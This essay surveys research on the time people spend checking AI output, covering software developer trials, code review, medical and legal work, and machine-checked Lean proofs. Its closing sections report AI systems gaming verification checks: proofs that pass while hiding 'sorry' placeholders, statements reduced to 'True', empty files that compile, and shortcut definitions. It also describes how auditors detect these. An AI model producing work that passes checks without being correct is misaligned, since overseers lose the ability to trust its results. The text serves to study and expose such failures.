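Familiarity with technology doesn't seem to protect against deference either. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label clearly affected harsh marks for those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but had no clear effect for their counterparts. The three researchers caution that the differences between such groups are uncertain. One of them, Rigissa Megalokonomou, said in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". The experts who scored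 the videos had received that warning and still failed to reject more than half of the planted errors. Her team is developing a training programme that shows teachers when their judgement is likely to fail.

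## How much time checking takes at work

Software development offers detailed timings of people working with AI, because programmers' tools record what they change and when. A programmer who receives code from an AI system has to decide whether to check it, as does someone who receives an explanation.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

Experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI in a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated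 coin toss then decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none, and mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers reported their own working times, but they usually also recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled a sample of the recordings in steps of about ten seconds.

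In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of this work. Without those 11 minutes, the task would still take 108, so reviewing doesn't account for the whole slowdown. The 9% may understate the time spent checking, though, because testing and debugging were counted separately, whether the developer or the AI had written the code.

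Much of the lost time probably went on output that the developers didn't keep. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing the changes and writing the code by hand. Under the general model, checking at 44% acceptance saves time only if reviewing a suggestion takes less than 44% of the time needed to write that code. This is only a rough guide, since a suggestion is usually much smaller than a task and developers often tried another prompt before giving up.

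So an AI tool can waste time even when checking its output takes much less work than producing it, and the trial is poor evidence for premise 2, that checking and producing take the same amount of work. The trial also fits poorly with the idea that AI helps only people who already know the subject, because the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers had most experience with. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, estimated that working without AI would have taken three more hours. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on familiarity moderate, and all 16 developers were skilled programmers even when a task was new to them. But the pattern makes sense, because experts need so little effort for familiar work that AI can't save them much.

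Becker and colleagues review earlier experiments in which developers finished small artificial tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. In the experiment with the largest gain, developers built a very basic web server and could see the automatic tests it had to pass, so checking took almost no work. The projects in METR's trial averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten. One developer said the AI lacked information about which odd-looking line had to stay because of older data.

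### Newer coding tools

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows how much task time changed when developers could use AI.

| Developers | Experiment | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
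| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the estimates unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others from joining. Tasks also became harder to time, because developers who ran several AI agents (systems that carry out longer tasks on their own) often did unrelated work while they waited.

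The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated from the same data that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If most of the missing tasks were of the second kind, the true saving was larger than 6%, but these data can't show how much larger.

People work faster still with later models on at least one task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, and a program's running time is easy to measure, so it is weak evidence about work whose results are slow to check.

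AI tools still struggle with other tasks. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) timed a handful of robotics developers on six tasks. On the first of two days, developers with an AI agent took at least as long as those without on every task, and finished only three of their 12 attempts within the time limit. On one task they ran out of time at 30 minutes, while the developers without AI finished in 14 and 26. With so few people, one or two slow developers could have produced much of the difference. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six current models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on its own work tasks, so someone at Epoch would still have to check the models' output.

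Since early 2025, the measured slowdown has probably turned into a time saving, but people's own estimates can't settle how large it is. In a survey published in May 2026, respondents told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

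### The reviewer's time

METR's trial counted the time developers spent revising their code after a colleague reviewed it, but not the time the colleague spent reviewing. At many companies, someone else reviews each code change before it is merged. If AI helps developers write more code, their reviewers have more to check.

In June 2025, a software company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI, measured in accepted pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. From early 2025 to April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

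Reviewers coped mainly by looking less closely. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

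Average review time on a developer's pull requests rose by about 12% after the developer started using AI. This is elapsed time, including hours when nobody was looking at the code, so it doesn't measure reviewers' attention. The pull requests also got larger. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

Reversals of accepted changes did not become more common. The lighter review may have been enough, either because the automated reviewers caught errors or because many of the earlier human comments were unnecessary. But reversals are a coarse measure of quality, since code that works but is hard to maintain would rarely be reversed. He and colleagues don't treat the flat reversal rate as proof that quality held up.

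Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pressure on reviewers in a much larger study. They compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. AI agents increased the lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Completed work items barely rose, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck.

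Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found an even wider gap among more than 100,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub. With all three generations of AI coding tools, developers saved 180% more changes but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people install. The researchers attribute this gap to the human work between saving a change and releasing it, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They didn't time that work, and some of the extra changes may have been too minor to justify a release. Still, simple arithmetic supports their explanation. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, even instant writing makes the whole process at most five times as fast.

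Reviewing also seems to change when an AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time each took. Running the code ranked about one place higher when an AI had written it, and writing feedback ranked lower. Reading the code seems to reassure reviewers less when they can't assume that its author understood it. These rankings are self-reported, though, and an activity can rise in rank without taking more time.

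Developers' own accounts of their time are consistent with this. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of those surveyed said they spent less time writing code, and the same people reported a shift towards verification over the course of the study. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), users of coding agents described what had made them lose time. Of 67 usable answers, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output, while only 18% mentioned the work of verifying it, which some said took more time than the agents saved.

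### Reading time in medicine

A doctor who edits an AI draft spends less time writing but more time reading, so timing only the writing overstates how much time the AI saves. In the X-ray case that Huang and colleagues worked through, the AI appeared to save time only after the researchers subtracted an allowance for reading its output and entering data, which a clinician at work would still have to do.

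AI systems now help write discharge summaries and emergency department notes. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that physicians continue to review these texts because an error could harm a patient. The time a careful review takes must depend heavily on how well the doctor knows the patient. A doctor who has treated the patient all week can notice from memory that a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. One who took over that morning has to go through the patient's record to find the same omission, and that is much of the work of writing a summary.

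Premise 2 could therefore be nearly true for the second doctor and clearly false for the first, although both are medical experts. A hospital that timed only doctors who knew their patients would underestimate the checking time for everyone else.

### The verification-value paradox in law

Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that checking often uses up whatever time AI saves a lawyer. He defines the net value of AI in legal practice as the efficiency gain, such as savings in time and salaries, minus the cost of manually verifying the output. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, and generative AI has no built-in connection to the facts. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, he says one study found false information in 17% to 33% of cases even with tools made for law firms. He concludes that lawyers must check everything exhaustively,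 and that any gain in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater cost of verification.

The last step doesn't follow from the duty alone. Suppose a memo takes a lawyer ten hours by hand. With an AI system, drafting takes one hour, including prompting, and checking takes three, so the lawyer saves six hours. A newer system then cuts drafting to ten minutes. The memo has no more claims to check than before, so checking still takes three hours and the lawyer now saves nearly seven.

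Checking time grows along with the gain if the lawyer uses the faster tool to produce more, such as a memo that cites 50 cases instead of ten. But the checking cancels the gain only if each extra case takes as long to check as it would have taken to find, read and write up by hand.

Yuvaraj expects the two to rise together because, he argues, the more lawyers trust AI, the more damaging its mistakes become and the more important it is to verify the output. Higher stakes can justify a more thorough check. But a lawyer who already checks every citation, as he says she must, has no more citations to check when the stakes rise.

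The duty keeps the checking time from falling, which is a weaker claim than the paradox but a sounder one. A lawyer who has to vouch for every citation must look up all of them, whether the AI invents one in five or one in five hundred. As long as she has to check the memo by hand, she can't save more than seven of the ten hours it takes, however good the AI becomes.

In legal work, how close the time spent checking comes to the time spent doing the work depends on the task. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* supports Yuvaraj with an invented example, in which AI does ten hours' worth of research and a lawyer might spend eight hours or more checking its 25 citations. Eight hours would allow about 19 minutes per case, a plausible time for looking it up and reading the relevant part. But a careful lawyer who did the research by hand would also read the cases before citing them, so much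 of the eight hours is already included in the ten. The AI saves her the searching and the writing.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, makes the strongest objections to the paradox. It points out that Yuvaraj offers no timing data, that much legal work isn't research, and that lawyers already verify the work of juniors and outside experts. It also says that editing a decent first draft is faster than starting from nothing, but gives no times to support this. Yuvaraj himself calls the paradox a hypothesis.

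According to the critique, many litigators also don't read the cases they cite. If so, checking AI research properly would take time they never used to spend, but comparing that time with their old routine would be unfair to the AI, because their earlier work was less reliable.

A lawyer with more than three decades' experience replied under the article that invented cases are a new burden. Someone may search for quite a while before concluding that a case doesn't exist, a problem that textbooks and case indexes don't cause. The lawyer also mentions omissions, where the paradox is best supported. To find out whether a memo has missed an important precedent, the lawyer has to search for precedents herself, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. But when she asks for a summary of a contract she has just negotiated, she can notice a missing clause from memory, so meeting the same duty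 of care takes her a few minutes.

Yuvaraj's formula also leaves out any improvement in the result. If the AI finds a useful case that the lawyer would have missed, it may be worth using even when it saves no time.

### When someone else has to check

The threat of court sanctions gives lawyers a reason to check, but judges still find invented cases in filings. A lawyer who files such a case without checking it leaves the checking to opposing counsel and the judge. *AI Debt* (2026) uses its title as the name for the obligation that builds up when people produce material with AI faster than they validate it. Like a loan, this obligation has a principal and an interest rate, but it often falls on someone other than the person who incurred it.

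In the general model, one person weighs the time saved against the time spent checking. When the sender saves the time and colleagues do the checking, the sender has no reason to count the time they spend. Suppose a report would take two hours to write by hand and takes ten minutes with AI, which saves the sender 110 minutes. If one colleague spends an extra half hour checking it because an AI wrote it, the two of them still save 80 minutes. If five colleagues each spend that extra half hour, the group loses 40 minutes, even though the sender still saves 110.

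In September 2025, BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that 40% said they had received some in the previous month. It came most often from peers, but 18% went from employees to their managers and 16% from managers to their teams. The figures are self-reported, and recipients had to guess whether an AI had written what they received, so some may have blamed AI for ordinary bad work.

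Software vendors have published surveys of self-reported time lost to checking. In one by Foxit, which sells document software, executives said AI saved them four hours and 36 minutes a week and that they spent four hours and 20 minutes validating its output. Other users reported saving three hours and 36 minutes and spending three hours and 50 minutes on review, a net loss of 14 minutes. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, estimates that correcting and rewriting poor output takes up 37% of the time AI saves. In a survey by the accounting software company Sage, 48% of finance professionals reported spending at least 15 hours a week on verification, which may include checks they would make without AI.

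These estimates are too far apart to average. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, and an error of that size would far exceed Foxit's 14-minute figure. The surveys are better evidence that people find checking burdensome than of how long it takes.

Open-source projects are especially exposed, because strangers can send them work. Someone might use a chatbot to write a convincing report of a security flaw in a minute, and a volunteer might need an hour to establish that the flaw doesn't exist. If nine in ten such reports are wrong, the project spends nine hours on false reports for every real flaw it finds. Ignoring them all would save the time but leave the real flaw in place. Many AI-generated pull requests already get no review at all, according to a study cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*

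*Credible, Not Always Correct* found that before acting on legal advice from AI, some Reddit users posted it for others to evaluate, which the study calls distributed counsel. The person asking may get free help from someone who knows the law. But checking takes the time of volunteers who may know no more law than the person asking, and who can't see the documents in the case.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official target counted accepted pull requests, so an hour that a reviewer spent finding a serious flaw did not help to meet it. The company could therefore report that it had doubled its output without recording what had happened to review.

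Unchecked work can take more effort to check later. Celik and Al-Hashimi call the outstanding checking "verification debt", and they define the term more narrowly than people often use it. An unchecked idea creates debt only once someone stops treating it as provisional and relies on it for a later claim or decision. The idea may be right, but nobody has established that it is.

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot when a company counts an order as a sale, and accepts the wrong explanation that it does so when the customer pays. On the first day, the analyst could check this by calling the accounts department. After three months, a forecast, a budget and a board presentation may depend on the explanation. The call would take no longer than before, but after learning of the mistake, someone would have to find and redo all the work that relied on it.

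Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that the comparison with debt has a limit, since a borrower can repay a loan in full but nobody can verify every statement behind a piece of research. Trying to would stop the work. They recommend checking only what the next important decision depends on. In the analyst's case, that would mean calling the accounts department before the forecast goes into the budget, and leaving the rest of the chatbot's explanation marked as unconfirmed.

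## Ways to make checking cheaper

People who check a chatbot's claims usually look for the source. In the think-aloud study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, the 16 researchers mostly did this outside the chatbot, by searching Google Scholar, opening references or looking for the claim in the original paper. Some asked the chatbot for better sources or put the same question to a second chatbot. Many of these checks failed because of the material the chatbot had provided.

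One postdoctoral researcher asked three times for sources in a new research area. She got invented references in academic format and kept getting the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Two other participants followed links that led to a missing page or the wrong one. A data scientist searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found the passage only after dropping the word "theory". Such searches failed altogether for participants who couldn't remember the chatbot's exact words or were searching for a paraphrase.

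Participants spent some of their time checking whether the chatbot had answered their question. Its replies often opened by restating the question, which made them look relevant. One participant wanted papers about storytelling in design projects on health, and noticed that the suggested papers weren't about storytelling. He suspected his prompt was at fault, so he reread the conversation and found that the first reply had mentioned storytelling without suggesting any papers on it.

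Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this moment may never come. None of the Gemini users used its built-in double-check function. A method that makes checking easier therefore has to work while the person is reading the answer. One chatbot did this by giving the page number of a quotation in a PDF the participant had uploaded.

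### Passages from the source or an explanation by an AI

Showing readers the relevant passages helps them check answers faster without missing more errors, at least for simple facts. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked 162 people in the United States to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what threatened the animal. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

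The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each of three aids: the full article as a PDF, only the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer and the question, or only an AI-written explanation of the answer. The catch rates and false alarm rates in the table follow from the other figures and the 30% error rate.

| Aid | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Answers judged correctly | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
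|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The paragraphs cut checking time by 28% and the AI explanations cut it by 45%, counting only the answers that people judged correctly. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made different kinds of errors. If 30 out of 100 answers were wrong, people with AI explanations would accept about 18 of the wrong answers, compared with eight for people with the full article and six for people with the paragraphs.

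By these averages, $d'$ was about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the AI explanations. So the explanations barely changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and mostly made them more willing to accept answers. Whether that is harmful depends on the AI's accuracy. If people kept these acceptance rates with an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time, those with explanations would judge 95% of answers correctly and those with paragraphs 84%. But anyone who accepted every answer unread would also be right 95% of the time, so the explanations would add almost nothing.

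The results depended on how complex the answer was. For short facts, such as a location, the aid made no detectable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with an AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate with the article than with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. People with paragraphs tended to reject complex answers, perhaps because three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm them. A summary may draw on the whole article, and software that picks paragraphs by their resemblance to the answer is unlikely to find what the answer leaves out. Irons and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results and call it preliminary.

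The researchers also excluded articles for which people had hardly opened the aid, so the figures come from people who looked at the evidence. Catch rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The researchers suggest offering several aids together, such as passages along with the full text, but they gave each participant only one.

Written explanations raised compliance in a larger experiment too. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 projects entered in a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI, especially when it recommended rejection. The written reasons didn't improve the quality of decisions compared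 with the recommendation alone.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, draws a harsher conclusion from newer results of the same experiment. Bare recommendations improved decisions compared with working alone, but recommendations with reasons did not. People who saw the reasons rejected more projects that an independent panel of experts wanted to keep. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI help did better than people working alone, though the reasons still added no benefit over the bare recommendation. We can't tell from either account which projects would have succeeded, because the researchers used the experts' opinions as the standard.

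An earlier version, Lane and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), suggests when an AI's reasons may help. On criteria that call for personal judgement, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. On measurable criteria, the reasons made no significant difference. Mouse movements showed that people who looked longer at the AI's rejections on measurable criteria overruled it more often, particularly when they had its reasons. These people probably differed in other ways too, but the result fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. Readers can check a statement about a measurable feature against the proposal, but they have nothing definite to compare with a fluent paragraph about promise or originality.

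### Shorter answers and expressions of doubt

A shorter answer leaves less to check, but it doesn't give the reader a reason to consult other sources. In the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, the less wordy chatbot helped learners notice logical errors but didn't lead them to use other resources more.

The researchers also tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its errors, but the effects on learning were mixed. When a chatbot hedges every statement, the reader can't tell which ones to check. She may become more cautious and disregard correct explanations along with wrong ones. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt need to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

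A chatbot can save its readers checking time by marking the statements it is unsure of, if those statements are more likely to be wrong than the rest. Suppose it makes 100 statements, ten of them wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain, including eight of the wrong ones. A reader who checks only those 20 can find eight of the ten errors with a fifth of the work. If the chatbot marks all 100, the marks don't help her choose which ones to check.

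Some evidence suggests that people catch more of an AI's errors when it gives the probability that its answer is right instead of explaining the answer. In experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, people caught 37.5% of the errors when the AI gave only that probability, and 16.2% when it gave a fluent explanation. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) notes that the researchers later revised their paper. They now report that the differences between the four kinds of support they compared fell just short of statistical significance, and that no kind works best for every task. The gap could still be real, but the study doesn't establish it.

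### Making the reader think before accepting

Designers can also require users to answer a question about the AI's work before moving on, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. This takes extra time for every AI answer, so it is worthwhile only if it catches enough errors that users would otherwise miss.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two exercises with 214 people who reviewed AI-generated plans for five writing tasks, together with a draft based on each plan. One task was to analyse nearly 1,000 words of product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

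Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who considered a changed step accepted the most. This was the only difference in overreliance between two groups that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that looking for assumptions works better than considering a changed step is therefore stronger than the evidence that either exercise works better than none. Looking for assumptions didn't appear to make people reject sound plans more often, and they didn't report a heavier mental load. Doing both exercises was no better than looking for assumptions alone.

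An analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks seems to contradict the main result. According to the paper, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy in this analysis, with less than half the control group's odds of an accurate judgement. But the order of all four groups is the reverse of that in the main result, and so is the difference between faulty and sound plans. The most likely explanation is that the statistical model predicted the odds of a wrong judgement and the paper reports them as the odds of a right one. If so, the adjusted analysis supports asking the assumptions question, even compared with asking no question. If the paper's description is correct, the question made participants less accurate.

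The two exercises also differed in how much help they gave. GPT-4o had written a list of assumptions for each step, and participants could choose from it or write their own. The question about a changed step came from a general template. Reading a plausible assumption may help someone notice a problem she wouldn't have thought of, so the benefit may have come from the list as much as from being made to think. That would matter especially to newcomers, who may lack the knowledge to find the problem even when a question makes them stop.

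Participants found the less effective question more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the most effective interventions against overreliance often frustrated people. A company that chose between such designs by user ratings could easily pick the less effective one.

### A second AI as critic

Several of the researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed used more than one chatbot. One, a doctoral student in law, was pleased to find "some common answer" in ChatGPT and Gemini. Comparing answers takes seconds, but two chatbots trained on many of the same texts can easily make the same mistake.

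Asking the same chatbot to reconsider may not help. According to MIT Sloan, when consultants challenged GPT-4's output, its replies became increasingly persuasive. The researchers recommend using separate "judge agents", AI systems that criticise the output of others. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) similarly proposes using a language model as a devil's advocate against AI explanations. The concern is that readers will simply agree with a smooth, plainly worded explanation.

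Merely believing that a second AI has checked an answer can make people less careful. Irons and colleagues told participants who saw AI explanations that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes identified a wrong answer as wrong anyway, which should have made the error easy to catch, yet participants caught only 40% of the errors. They probably caught an even smaller share when the explanation supported the wrong answer. Participants trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. But they had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among people given the article.

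Giving people arguments both for and against an AI's solution seems to work better. In another experiment, people could not verify an AI's solutions. Seeing its reasoning steps, summaries of those steps or explanations written afterwards made them more likely to accept a solution, whether it was right or wrong. Only arguments on both sides helped them tell right solutions from wrong ones. One possible reason is that it is harder for an AI to argue convincingly against a correct answer than against a wrong one, so readers can learn something by comparing the two arguments. Irons and colleagues caution that such explanations may reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

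Criticism is most useful to a non-expert when it points to something she can look up. In the example of the medical paper and the t-test, a critic might write that the test assumes independent measurements, but the medical team took five readings from each patient. A non-expert would probably never have thought of this, but she can find the assumption in a textbook and the number of readings in the paper. If the critic writes only that the analysis "may oversimplify the statistical assumptions", she has no way to check it.

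The number of objections also matters. Suppose an explanation contains 20 statements, two of them wrong, and each takes five minutes to check, or 100 minutes in all. If the critic flags six statements, including both wrong ones, the reader can find the errors in 30 minutes. If it flags 15, she needs 75 minutes and might reasonably stop reading the objections. If it misses an error, a reader who checks only the objections will miss it too. Similarly, in the audit of research reports, the claims that experts and the AI agent both got wrong stayed wrong.

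### Asking for an answer that can be tested

An AI can give its answer in a form that a computer can test, rather than argue about it. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of requiring this on 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every plus-shaped group of yellow squares turns light blue.

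The researchers gave the puzzles to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model. In one condition, it only had to produce the finished grid. In the others, it had to write a program that carries out the rule, and anyone can run such a program on the worked examples to see whether it reproduces them. The model solved 93 puzzles when it only had to give the answer and 68, or 25 fewer, with the best program-writing method. Of the 100 puzzles solved by any method, 28 were solved only with answers alone and seven only with programs.

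Part of the gap may reflect computing effort, since the answer-only method could call the model more often than any of the program methods. But the answer-only method was also more efficient at low effort. The program methods needed between five and ten calls per puzzle to match what it achieved with about 1.4. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer Gemini model, the answer-only method's lead grew to more than 30 puzzles, so better models may not close the gap.

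In each run of 120 puzzles, at most two programs that failed to reproduce the examples gave the right final answer, so discarding the programs that failed this test lost almost nothing. But many wrong programs passed. The model found a program that fitted every example for 106 puzzles, and on at least 38 of these the program it submitted gave a wrong answer for the new grid. Difficulty in writing a fitting program can't explain most of the failures, because the model also found one for 27 of the 28 puzzles it solved only when it gave answers alone.

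On the puzzles where a program passed the test, that program was right at most 64% of the time, while the untested answers were right on 77.5% of all puzzles. Someone who knew both track records would have had better reason to believe an untested answer than a program that had passed every test. A graph colouring works as a certificate because checking every line settles whether the colouring is valid. Checking a program against the examples shows only whether it fits them, and several different rules may do that.

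The system could test programs against the examples, which it couldn't do with answers alone, and this saved computing effort. It could stop once it had two programs that fitted all the examples but gave different answers for the new grid. With a limit of 16 attempts, this saved 38% of them without losing accuracy. Stopping at the first program that fitted saved 73%, but the system solved about ten fewer puzzles. Two programs that disagree also help a reader, because they show that the examples don't settle the rule and that at least one of the explanations is wrong.

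Writing a method out as a program can also expose a hidden choice. In a second part of the study, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues rewrote published methods for correcting errors in quantum computers and came across a setting that a standard software package doesn't let users change. With that setting in use, one part of the method failed about 5% of the time instead of 48%.

The study involved no human readers, so it doesn't show how long a person would take to check such a program. Running it takes moments and requires no knowledge of the subject. Finding out why it fails on a new case means reading the code, which could take longer than solving the puzzle. The quality of the test matters more than the format. The puzzles came with only a few examples, whereas the researchers judged the quantum programs on 200,000 cases not used to develop them. A reader who asks a chatbot for a formula that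 fits her data can run a similar test on a small scale by holding back part of the data and seeing whether the formula predicts it.

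## What remains to be checked when a machine verifies a proof

A program that reproduces a puzzle's few examples can still get the next grid wrong. Mathematicians have a much stronger test, because a computer can check every step of a proof. If checking is easy in any field, it is easy in this one, so mathematics is a good place to find out what is left for people to do.

Programs that verify proofs are called proof assistants. In Lean, a widely used one, a person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The proof's author therefore doesn't have to be reliable. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, explain that the checking program is deliberately small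 so that people can audit it, and that a large shared library lets new proofs build on results that Lean has already checked. If a formal proof passes and uses no unproved assumptions, it can be wrong only if the checker has an error.

The kernel can determine whether an argument is valid, but not whether the formal statement matches what its author meant or whether anyone understands why the statement is true.

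### Proofs with a hidden gap

Even a proof that Lean processes without reporting an error may be incomplete, so checking its validity also requires looking for gaps. In unfinished work, people can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will accept the statement provisionally, normally with a warning. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, looked for this placeholder in every proof by three small AI models that Lean had processed without reporting an error. In one setting, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B seemed to have solved 44 of 659 problems from a university mathematics competition, but 19 of the 44 proofs relied on the placeholder, which a fault in one of Lean's commands had hidden.

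The researchers found no such proofs from the other two models, so 19 in 44 is not a typical rate. To find the gaps, they added one line to each file so that Lean would list every axiom the proof uses. Anyone can run that check without knowing the mathematics.

The list doesn't expose a shortcut in a definition, because it changes what the statement means but leaves its proof valid. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through such shortcuts.

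### What the formal statement says

A file can compile without stating the theorem. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an AI system that had to translate theorems into Lean. In its first run, all five files were empty, and they compiled because an empty file contains no errors. The developers then required at least one definition, but a definition that declared a mathematical property to be simply "True" met that requirement. The paper lists five such failures, each of which passed the test that had caught the previous one.

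The same thing can happen on a large scale. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated a verified C compiler into Lean. The whole project seemed to build without errors until an audit found that Lean had compiled only the top-level file. The audit also found 1,091 statements that the translation had reduced to "True". The team rebuilt those statements before relying on any later check.

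These failures are easy to see once someone opens the file, but spotting others requires knowledge of both Lean and the subject. For example, if someone writes the seventh root of 12 as 12^(1/7) using whole numbers, Lean rounds 1/7 down to 0, so the result is 1. *ProofVMM* (2026) warns that Lean also returns default values, without an error message, for expressions that mathematicians would normally call undefined.

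A formal theorem can also hold only because its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. The formal version looked faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematical language, but two of its assumptions were contradictory. The researchers now test for this by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and seeing whether the proof still compiles. In *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the researchers checked for the same problem by having an AI agent spend several hours trying to prove more than they believed possible. Success would have suggested that something was wrong with the formal version.

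### Ten proofs and 218 definitions

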